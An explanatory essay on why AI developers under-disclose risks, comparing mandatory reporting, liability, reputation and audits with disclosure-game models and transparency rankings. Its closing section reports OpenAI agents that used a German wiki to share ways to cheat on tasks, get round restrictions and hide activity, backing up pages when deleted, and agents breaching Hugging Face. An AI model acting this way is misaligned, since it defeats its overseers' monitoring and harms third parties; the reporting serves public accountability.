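# Getting AI Developers to Disclose Risks: Mandatory Reporting, Liability, Reputation and Audits Compared

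## What is there to disclose, and why would an AI developer hold it back?

AI risk disclosure means telling people outside a company what it knows about the dangers of its AI systems and how it manages them. The company may be a developer that trains the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a deployer that uses them in a product or service, such as a hospital, a bank or a software firm. Either may inform customers, regulators, other companies or the public, through a published report, a confidential filing or an inspector's visit.

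In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) points out that society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because they hold most of the expertise and technology. They disclose rather little. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Law and economics, the study of how legal rules change what people and firms find worthwhile, offers an explanation that does not depend on bad faith. Disclosure burdens a company, and much of the benefit goes to others.

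### Findings, incidents and practices

Hazard evidence is any finding that a system is dangerous in some way. Much of it comes from pre-release tests, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful.

Some evidence of hazards comes from real-world incidents. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights or property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". A reporting rule that covers only incidents therefore leaves out near misses.

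Governance practices are the testing, monitoring, security and release rules a company uses to find and control risks. Several developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. The framework doesn't show whether staff follow it, and that information is harder to get.

| Kind of information | Example | Who has it first | Who could act on it |
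|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard evidence from tests | A model writes working attack code | The developer and any outside testers it lets in | Users, makers of the software at risk, regulators, rivals |
| Incidents | A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | The deployer, the user or the victim | Courts, insurers, regulators, other deployers |
| Governance practices | Who can stop a launch, and whether anyone has | The developer | Regulators, investors, insurers, courts |

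*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share evidence of risks and descriptions of safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. They would share technical details of how they train their models only with governments, since a rival could copy them.

Often only the developer sees an AI system's training and testing. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a comparable one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders can repeat the work as a check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators have no independent way to find out what internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Once a system is released, regulators can draw on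 user reports, outside research and scrutiny from competitors.

Harm from AI systems in use comes to light outside the developer. Deployers are well placed to notice it, but many don't look. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse. Users and victims can also report what they saw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for their accounts, from preventing a repeat to estimating risks for insurance policies. But they usually don't know what caused the harm. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, saw it turn deceptive and aggressive. Microsoft never published a report on the incident, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes, so those users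 could not learn why it happened.

### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and claims nobody can check

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something that matters to another party's decision and that the other party cannot easily find out. The asymmetry between AI developers and everyone else takes three forms, which call for different remedies.

Hidden facts are facts about the system itself, such as how often it fails and what it can do in the wrong hands. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that hidden facts can drive good products out of a market. Suppose that half the AI systems on sale are careful products worth $100 to a buyer and half are careless ones worth $40, and that buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer will then pay about $70. A developer that spends $80 on making a careful product loses money on every sale, so it leaves the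 market or stops being careful. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) applies the idea to AI and reports a second problem. People who have already chosen a system misjudge how far to trust it and which tasks to give it when they lack good information about its quality.

Hidden conduct is what a company does out of public view, such as how long it tests a model before release. A lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, is partly about such testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch its GPT-4o model a day ahead of a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly (Ramakrishnan cites both filings). A customer who signed up on launch day could not have known which account was correct.

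Companies also make public claims that outsiders cannot verify. A developer may publish a long document in which its model passes every test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that such material rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, shows whether the results hold more generally, or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more does not solve this, because readers have to take the new material on trust too.

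A company's silence about a risk is just as hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues warn that one company may manage a risk well and never mention it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, while another mentions the risk and does nothing. Their 32% therefore measures what outsiders can see, not the share of careless firms. Developers also can't disclose risks they haven't looked for, and in Ramakrishnan's view some of the worst risks, such as AI systems that evade human control, are not yet well understood by anyone.

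### Harm to people who are not customers

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. If a person pays to use an AI image generator and makes fake sexual pictures of a classmate, the developer is paid while the classmate bears the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* cites non-consensual imagery as an example of this market failure, and adds that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

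A developer has less commercial reason to disclose a risk when the harm would fall on people other than its customers. Customers who fear for themselves will pay more for a safe product or leave an unsafe one, so a seller has some reason to address their fears. The classmate has no subscription to cancel, so the developer would earn nothing by warning her, even though the warning would help her.

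One counter-argument, familiar from securities law, is that a duty to tell investors about financial risks will bring out most harm to others too, because that harm eventually reaches the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument by checking, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether company filings from before and after the incident mentioned that type of risk. The filings did so in 67% of cases for system failures (errors, malfunctions and security breaches), but in only 2% for harm to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power.

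Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but the filings did not cover that type of risk.

The comparison depends on sorting risks into 24 broad types, which the researchers did largely with language models. But even when they counted a mention of any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents still had no match in the filings. The filings are written for investors, so they focus on investors' concerns. A harm becomes one of those concerns when somebody can make the company pay for it, and hardly anybody can do that for the most diffuse harms.

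### The private account

Kolt and colleagues name four losses that a developer risks by reporting: it may give away commercial secrets, damage its reputation, provide evidence to people who want to sue, and lose customers to competitors that keep quiet. It also risks delay, since a finding that calls for more testing can postpone a launch, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that a developer can lose market share when a launch is postponed.

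Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Detailed results of a weapons-related test might help someone who wants to cause harm, and openness about safeguards can help attackers get around them. But developers can also use these reasons as pretexts. A company might keep its training data secret to protect intellectual property and security, or to conceal that it used copyrighted work without a licence, and outsiders cannot tell which. A partial solution is to vary the detail with the audience. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured giving broad findings to the public and specifics to trusted technical bodies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise recommends high-level public statements, redacted reports and secure audits.

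Developers also have reasons to disclose. A hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that can document its testing, and a record of diligence can help in court. Under the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. Silence may also look suspicious, which should push the better firms to disclose.

Let B be the developer's own benefit from disclosing a finding, C its own cost, and E the benefit to everyone else. Left to itself, the developer discloses only if B is greater than C, even though society as a whole gains whenever B + E is greater than C. With invented figures of $2 million for B, $10 million for C and $50 million for E, disclosure would leave society $42 million better off but the developer $8 million worse off, so the developer stays silent.

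### Four instruments

Each of the main ways to get the information out changes some part of that sum.

Reputation works through customers, employees, investors and the press, who reward candour or punish concealment. It is the main influence on what a company reveals when disclosure is voluntary.

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The force of such a duty depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch the company and make it pay. In the earlier example, staying silent saves the developer $8 million. If the fine is $40 million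 and the chance of enforcement is one in ten, the expected penalty is $4 million, so the developer still saves money by staying silent. If the chance is one in four, the expected penalty rises to $10 million and silence costs more than it saves.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so E becomes partly the company's own concern. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In California's standard jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the test is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused however careful it was. In the traditional cases Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger owes compensation to an injured neighbour even after taking every reasonable precaution. Under either rule,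 a company can pay no more than it has. A firm with $5 billion in assets that causes $200 billion in damage is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full, and the victims bear the remaining loss, as an article in Lawfare explains.

In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices. Its main use is to test claims that nobody else can verify. It can also uncover hidden conduct if the auditor is allowed to read internal records and interview staff.

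In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues caution that proposals for regulating AI often use tools that don't fit the harms they target. They recommend measures that directly address missing information, such as adverse event reporting, and are wary of relying on outside audits without some oversight of the auditors, whose independence is hard to secure.

### A test in four steps

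Information about a risk does good only if the company looks for the risk, the company reports what it finds, the report is true and complete, and somebody acts on it. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only about 41% of the time.

Marlow, an invented developer, is about to release a new model and wants to know whether it can attack software. The example is realistic, since in April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

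Marlow can test whether its model is able to hack software in two ways. A quick test leaves the model's safeguards on and asks it to break into a program. The model refuses, and Marlow records a pass. A slow test removes the safeguards, gives the model specialist tools and hundreds of attempts, and takes five weeks. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that commercial pressure pushes companies towards evaluations that confirm a product is ready to launch. If Marlow chooses the quick test, it can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Concern for its reputation gives Marlow little reason to run the slow test, because outsiders don't know it had a choice. Negligence law might give it more reason, if Marlow expects a jury to ask one day why it skipped that test.

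Suppose Marlow runs the slow test, and the model finds three unknown flaws in a program that many hospitals use and writes a working attack on one of them. Marlow must then decide whether to report this. The hospitals are not its customers, so a warning would mostly benefit strangers. An announcement could delay the launch, alarm investors and reveal to rivals what the model can do. A confidential report to the program's makers and a government cybersecurity agency would avoid some of these drawbacks. A legal duty to report, with a credible expected penalty, could outweigh others. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise that the report will not be held against the company or will count against it less, could also do so.

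If Marlow does report, it still chooses the words. It could write "The model showed moderate skill at security tasks", which is arguably true but leaves out the working attack, the hospitals and the number of attempts. A reader of the published version cannot tell that anything is missing, and Marlow has a defensible reason to be vague, since a full account might help an attacker. An auditor who could read the test logs under a confidentiality agreement would see what was left out.

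A complete report has to reach people who can use it. The program's makers can write a fix, and the hospitals have to install it. A regulator can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards if it employs someone who understands the logs. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs security good enough to keep the report from leaking, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence.

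## If silence looks suspicious, why does every developer not disclose?

If customers treat silence as a bad sign, a developer with a fairly safe product should want to prove it. Once it does, the developers still silent look worse, so the next-safest has a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unraveling, and in theory it ends with every firm except the worst disclosing. The argument dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and later work usually credits it to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, among others. Under their assumptions, a law that forces sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

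### Five labs

Suppose five AI labs sell similar products that will do $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40 of harm to the average customer. Each lab knows its own figure. Buyers know the five figures but not which lab has which. They reduce what they will pay by the harm they expect, which for a silent lab is the average harm of all the silent labs.

If all five are silent, buyers subtract $20 from each. The labs at $0 and $10 do better by publishing their figures, so they publish. The average of the remaining three, at $20, $30 and $40, is $30, so the lab at $20 now gains by publishing too. The average of the last two is $35, so the lab at $30 also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the only silent lab is at $40, so it makes no difference to that lab whether it publishes.

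Vague statements don't help a seller hide low quality. Grossman imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples and may say anything true about the contents. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that the seller's best response is to reveal everything.

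The result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers know the lab has the information, can check what it tells them, and draw the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that buyers care about the harm because they suffer it themselves.

### Disclosure that costs something

In the early 1980s the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model, such as the work of verifying a claim or the commercial value of a secret. A small cost may not change the outcome. If disclosure costs each of the five labs $3 per customer, the process runs to the end as before. At $8 it stops early, and the labs at $30 and $40 both stay silent. The lab at $30 would bear $38 if it disclosed (its own harm plus the cost), while buyers subtract only $35 if it stays silent alongside the lab at $40.

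Buyers' expectations can also change the outcome. If buyers believed that only the worst lab keeps quiet, they would subtract $40 for silence, and the lab at $30 would then pay the $8 to disclose. Both this outcome and the quieter one are stable. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, proves that when there are two such outcomes, firms prefer the one with less disclosure. In the example, the two worst labs lose $35 each in the quieter outcome, but $38 and $40 when buyers expect disclosure. An industry therefore has some reason to keep customers from expecting openness.

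With many labs, a formula gives the number that stay silent. Let harm range evenly from $0 to $100 and let disclosure cost c per customer. A lab with harm h is indifferent when its total burden from disclosing equals the average harm of the silent labs, all of which are worse than it is:

h + c = (h + 100) / 2, so h = 100 − 2c.

At a cost of $10, labs with harm above $80 stay silent, which is a fifth of them. At $50 nobody discloses.

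A disclosure cost does not always produce silence. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that unraveling can still happen despite a cost when very bad outcomes are common enough. If the harm from the worst of the five labs were $400 instead of $40, the average harm would rise to $92, and the other four would rather pay even $50 each than have buyers confuse them with it. The result is the opposite when the differences between firms shrink towards nothing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies sellers who differ only in how old their information is. The older the information, the less difference a little more age makes, so any cost of certification prevents full disclosure. Sellers with fresh information get it certified, and those with stale information keep quiet. An AI developer that has updated its model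 several times since testing it may be in a similar position to the sellers with stale information.

Disclosure costs also vary from firm to firm, and outsiders can't see them. A careful lab with a valuable secret might stay silent while a mediocre lab with nothing to protect publishes, so a buyer who treats every silent lab as dangerous will sometimes be wrong. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and differed widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which older models with a single fixed cost rule out.

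### Evidence that may not exist

Buyers may not know whether a silent lab has anything to disclose. Milgrom saw that the argument depended on buyers knowing this. Buyers in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom called an extreme form of the assumption that reports can be checked.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold news whose disclosure would move the share price but not affect future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no news and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

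Suppose there are 200 labs, and the harm from their products again ranges evenly from $0 to $100 per customer. Half of the labs have tested their products and hold evidence of the true figure, which they can disclose for free. The other half have no evidence and no way to show that they have none.

The 100 labs without evidence are silent and have an average harm of $50. Among the 100 with evidence, those above some cutoff h are silent too. There are 100 − h of them, and their average harm is (100 + h) / 2. Buyers subtract the average for the whole silent group:

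[100 × 50 + (100 − h)(100 + h) / 2] / (200 − h).

A lab exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so this average must equal h. Multiplying out gives h² − 400h + 20,000 = 0. The solution between 0 and 100 is h = 100(2 − √2), or about 58.6.

So about 41% of the labs that hold evidence stay silent even though disclosure is free, because their products do $79 of harm on average and buyers subtract less than $59 from what they will pay. This hurts the labs without evidence, because buyers treat their products as $8.60 worse than they are. Some labs with slightly worse than average products, which do between $50 and $58.60 of harm, still disclose so that buyers don't group them with the silent labs.

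Even a little doubt about whether a lab has evidence has a large effect. If a share p of all labs lacks evidence, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 100 / (1 + √p). The last row of the table uses an equation from Bertomeu and colleagues that combines this doubt with a fixed cost.

| Labs without evidence | Cost of disclosing, per customer | Harm above which informed labs stay silent | Informed labs that stay silent |
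|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | 0% |
| None | $10 | $80 | 20% |
| 1% | $0 | $90.90 | 9% |
| 10% | $0 | $76 | 24% |
| 50% | $0 | $58.60 | 41% |
| 50% | $10 | $48.20 | 52% |

Outsiders may also be unsure how much evidence a firm has. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a trader can hide the early part of a trading record. Investors don't know when the record began, so a trader with many poor early returns can pass for one with a shorter history. A lab could do much the same by running twelve rounds of tests and publishing only the last three.

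### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's argument covers only statements that a third party can verify cheaply, such as a diamond's weight. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which isn't detailed enough for anyone to test. "Our model is safe" is also too vague to test. If the lab with a harm of $40 can claim $0 and nobody can contradict it, buyers will ignore every such claim and go back to assuming the $20 average for all five labs.

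Unraveling can also fail when evidence proves only part of a claim. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that it breaks down when some senders have no message that sets them apart from everyone else. Suppose buyers can check only the result of a basic test, which the labs at $0, $10 and $20 pass and the other two fail. The three labs announce that they passed, and buyers subtract the average, $10, from each. The safest lab cannot show that it is safer than the lab at $20, so it earns nothing from being safer.

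A seller can also hide bad results when the buyer can't take in all the data. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of it, say five test results out of twenty. The seller reports the best five. A sceptical buyer infers that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five, but can't tell whether they are slightly worse or terrible. A developer that publishes a long safety report can similarly put its best results in the summary, knowing that most customers will read only that.

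Grossman proposes warranties for cases where quality is hard to verify. A buyer may not be able to judge a car's quality but can easily see when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate a business customer if its software agent deletes the customer's files. Such a promise is worth little if nobody can trace the harm to the product, or if the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

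### Harm to someone else

In the five-lab example, buyers pay less for a harmful product because they expect to suffer the harm. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of it falls on strangers. Buyers who care only about themselves then count harms of $0, $1, $2, $3 and $4. If all the labs are silent, buyers subtract the average, $2, from what they will pay, so even the safest lab gains only $2 per customer by disclosing. A disclosure cost of $3 per customer, which made no difference before, now keeps all five labs silent. If strangers bear all the harm, any disclosure cost is enough to keep them silent.

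Buyers in this situation may assume the worst about every silent lab and still buy, because other people would suffer the harm. That fits what Allmendinger and colleagues found in company filings, which usually covered system failures but hardly ever harm to democratic processes.

A regulator could restore the pressure to disclose, because Milgrom's model also applies to a firm trying to persuade its regulator. A regulator that cares about bystanders and can block a product could treat a missing test result as a failed test. The firm would then have the same reason to reveal a good result as a seller facing a worried customer.

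### Do people suspect silence enough?

Economists have run laboratory tests of the last assumption, that people draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave some participants, the senders, a private number each, which they could reveal or withhold. Other participants, the receivers, had to guess it. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld numbers, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected lenient guesses withheld more.

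Montero and Sheth built on this game in *Naivety about hidden information* to see whether more realistic conditions would make people warier. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to a sender. The sender either revealed it truthfully or left a blank, and two receivers then guessed the number. A sender earned more when the guesses were higher, up to 110 points if both receivers guessed 5. A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess and fewer the further off the guess was. Participants played 30 rounds, and each pair of receivers met a different sender every round, which limited the effect of reputation.

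If unraveling worked, every sender with a 2 or higher would reveal it, and receivers would guess 1 when they saw a blank. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. In one version of the experiment, the two receivers could discuss the blank for up to 60 seconds before guessing. In another, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the receivers as customers.

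Neither change helped. In every version, a large proportion of senders with numbers above 1 withheld them, and receivers believed the hidden numbers were significantly higher than they were. Receivers' guesses after a chat, or in the restaurant version, did not differ significantly from those in the basic game. Senders with middling numbers also made a mistake, because they would have earned more by revealing them more often, given how receivers actually guessed. So even a firm with a decent product may misjudge how much it loses by staying silent.

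The worst firms benefit when buyers are naive. If buyers of the five labs' products always subtracted $20 for silence, no matter which labs had already disclosed, the labs at $0 and $10 would publish and disclosure would stop there. The labs at $30 and $40 would then be discounted by only $20, less than their products deserve.

Senders in both experiments could only reveal a number or hide it. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, also allowed partial disclosure. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's revealed everything, and the others sent vague messages. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that real senders often have verifiable information about several attributes, so they can choose which to mention. A developer describing an AI model can also be vague and choose which attributes to mention.

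### Which assumptions fail for frontier AI?

The assumption that buyers bear the harm is clearly false for many of the most serious risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). The hospitals in the Marlow example, for instance, were not customers. The assumption holds better for ordinary defects, such as bugs that a coding assistant introduces.

Whether outsiders can verify a claim depends on what the claim is about. They can repeat some tests on a model that is on sale, so a developer that publishes a flattering result runs some risk of being exposed. But they cannot repeat tests on a model that the developer uses only internally, or see whether managers overruled the safety staff before a launch.

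Disclosure certainly burdens developers, but people dispute how much. Developers know the burden best and have an obvious reason to exaggerate it. Their fear of helping rivals is probably the hardest part to judge, and confidential reports might reduce that fear.

How well Dye's explanation fits is also open to dispute. Smith suggests that the costs of disclosure better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts that they must file. Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, where results arrive at times that investors can't predict. Frontier developers resemble both cases. If a developer's safety framework commits it to testing for cyberattack skills, customers can assume that it has results, and a missing result should worry them. Outsiders can't assume this about a newly discovered kind of failure or an unannounced model.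 Developers also decide whether to test at all, so the share of them without evidence depends partly on their own choices.

It is also unclear how far the experiments on scepticism apply to people who buy AI. A bank's procurement team can ask a supplier for a test result and treat a refusal as a sign of a bad result, which the players in these games could not do. Someone choosing a chatbot at home is less likely to ask, and may never find out that the product was worse than its maker implied. They therefore get little of the repeated feedback that might teach them to be suspicious.

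If doubt about what evidence exists is a large part of the problem, a fairly modest rule could help. Developers would have to publish a truthful list of the tests they had run, but not the results. In the example with 200 labs, buyers could use the list to tell the 100 labs with evidence from the 100 without. They could then treat silence from a lab with evidence as bad news, and the 41% could no longer hide among the labs that had none. The rule would work only if someone could check the list, and it would do little for people who are not customers. It might also tempt some labs to run fewer tests.

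## Has concern for reputation made AI companies open about risks?

Concern for reputation has led AI companies to disclose some information, but unevenly. In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI spoke about the problem only after outsiders had found it.

Reputation disciplines a company when outsiders can see what it did, trace the conduct to it, and withhold something it wants, such as sales, recruits or political goodwill. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million in goodwill by announcing a failure, but $60 million if outsiders discovered it first. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding the failure costs $60 million × p on average, so announcing it is cheaper only when p is above one third. The chance may well be that high for a failure on a public website, but it probably isn't for one on the company's own servers, unless an employee talks.

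Whether concern for reputation makes companies open also depends on how people treat those that disclose failures. If disclosing a failure did as much damage as having it discovered, a developer would always prefer to stay silent and hope nobody found out.

### What customers pay for

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models what they will pay for. In the paper, one AI developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the developer's.

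The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for travellers. An agency's cost of serving each traveller is

cost = a + b / n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that imperfect training can add, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β reflects how quickly more data helps. The first few thousand examples therefore prevent more accidents than the next few thousand.

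An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer, however, may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose three agencies each lose $100,000 a year to bad advice, and $90,000 of extra training would halve those losses, saving $150,000. If the developer can recover only half of the saving through higher fees, it skips the training, because the $75,000 it would receive is less than the training costs.

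In Tsoy's model, the agencies know how much safety training the developer has done when they negotiate. Real customers usually don't, so a developer that wants to charge for its training has to tell them about it and convince them. This gives developers a commercial reason to disclose, but only for some risks. The model covers errors that embarrass the firm using the chatbot, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a chatbot that is less likely to help someone attack a hospital.

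### Thirteen companies, one hundred indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers reveal about their main models and how they build and distribute them. Academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, launched it in 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as the main sources of its training data; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after release, such as how people use it.

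The researchers asked each company for a report on its practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices or disclose more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

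Much of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index rather than from companies becoming less open. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, so a company that changed nothing could lose points. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, a drop of roughly 6 points instead of 17.

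Some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stricter indicators also can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points when Amazon lost only 2. Mistral lost 37, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and left the 2025 report to the researchers, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

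Cooperation with the index also fell. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% (7 of 23) in 2025. This comparison may also exaggerate the change, because the researchers widened the set of companies they approached. All nine companies in both editions wrote reports in 2024, and seven of them did so in 2025. Still, 16 companies evidently thought they could turn down a well-known ranking without much harm to their business.

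Scores for 2025 vary widely. IBM's 95 is the highest in the history of the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, are in a middle group that averages 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have no reason to reach the top.

That is plausible, though a ranking can't show the companies' motives. The five companies compete to build the most capable models and may simply have similar secrets to protect. But if concern for reputation strongly influenced them, at least one should have seen an advantage in being much more open than the other four.

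The top three companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. On topics such as training data and computing power, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average as the rest. This may be because business customers can ask a supplier difficult questions before they sign a contract. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, is only in the middle group.

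A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has disclosed much about risks, since many of the points are for information about data, computing and distribution. Companies tend to publish the results of their risk evaluations, but they say much less about their methods, often too little for anyone to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, although such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

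### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them.

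OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. But a company that keeps its promise without publishing evidence then gets the same score as one that ignores it, so the public can't tell which to reward and which to punish.

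Rankings also depend heavily on what the researchers count. OpenAI led this one, but it fell from second place in 2023 to near the bottom in 2025 among the six companies included in all three editions of the transparency index. A reader could not have predicted from either ranking what OpenAI would do when its systems misbehaved and nobody outside the company had noticed.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. Over about two months, they made more than 15,000 edits and turned the site into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them, get round the company's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents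 created backups.

In July, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed that breach but did not mention the wiki. The fullest account of what happened inside the company is Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

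Outsiders found the wiki in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Nobody had tipped them off, and they were not auditing OpenAI's systems (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

The researchers still had to connect the edits to a company. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and to repeated later visits by OpenAI employees. The evidence would have been weaker if the agents had chosen less revealing names.

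OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it hadn't seen. After publication, it confirmed the incident and explained its silence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and considered it similar to cases the company had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. OpenAI added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that it was "past time" to define one.

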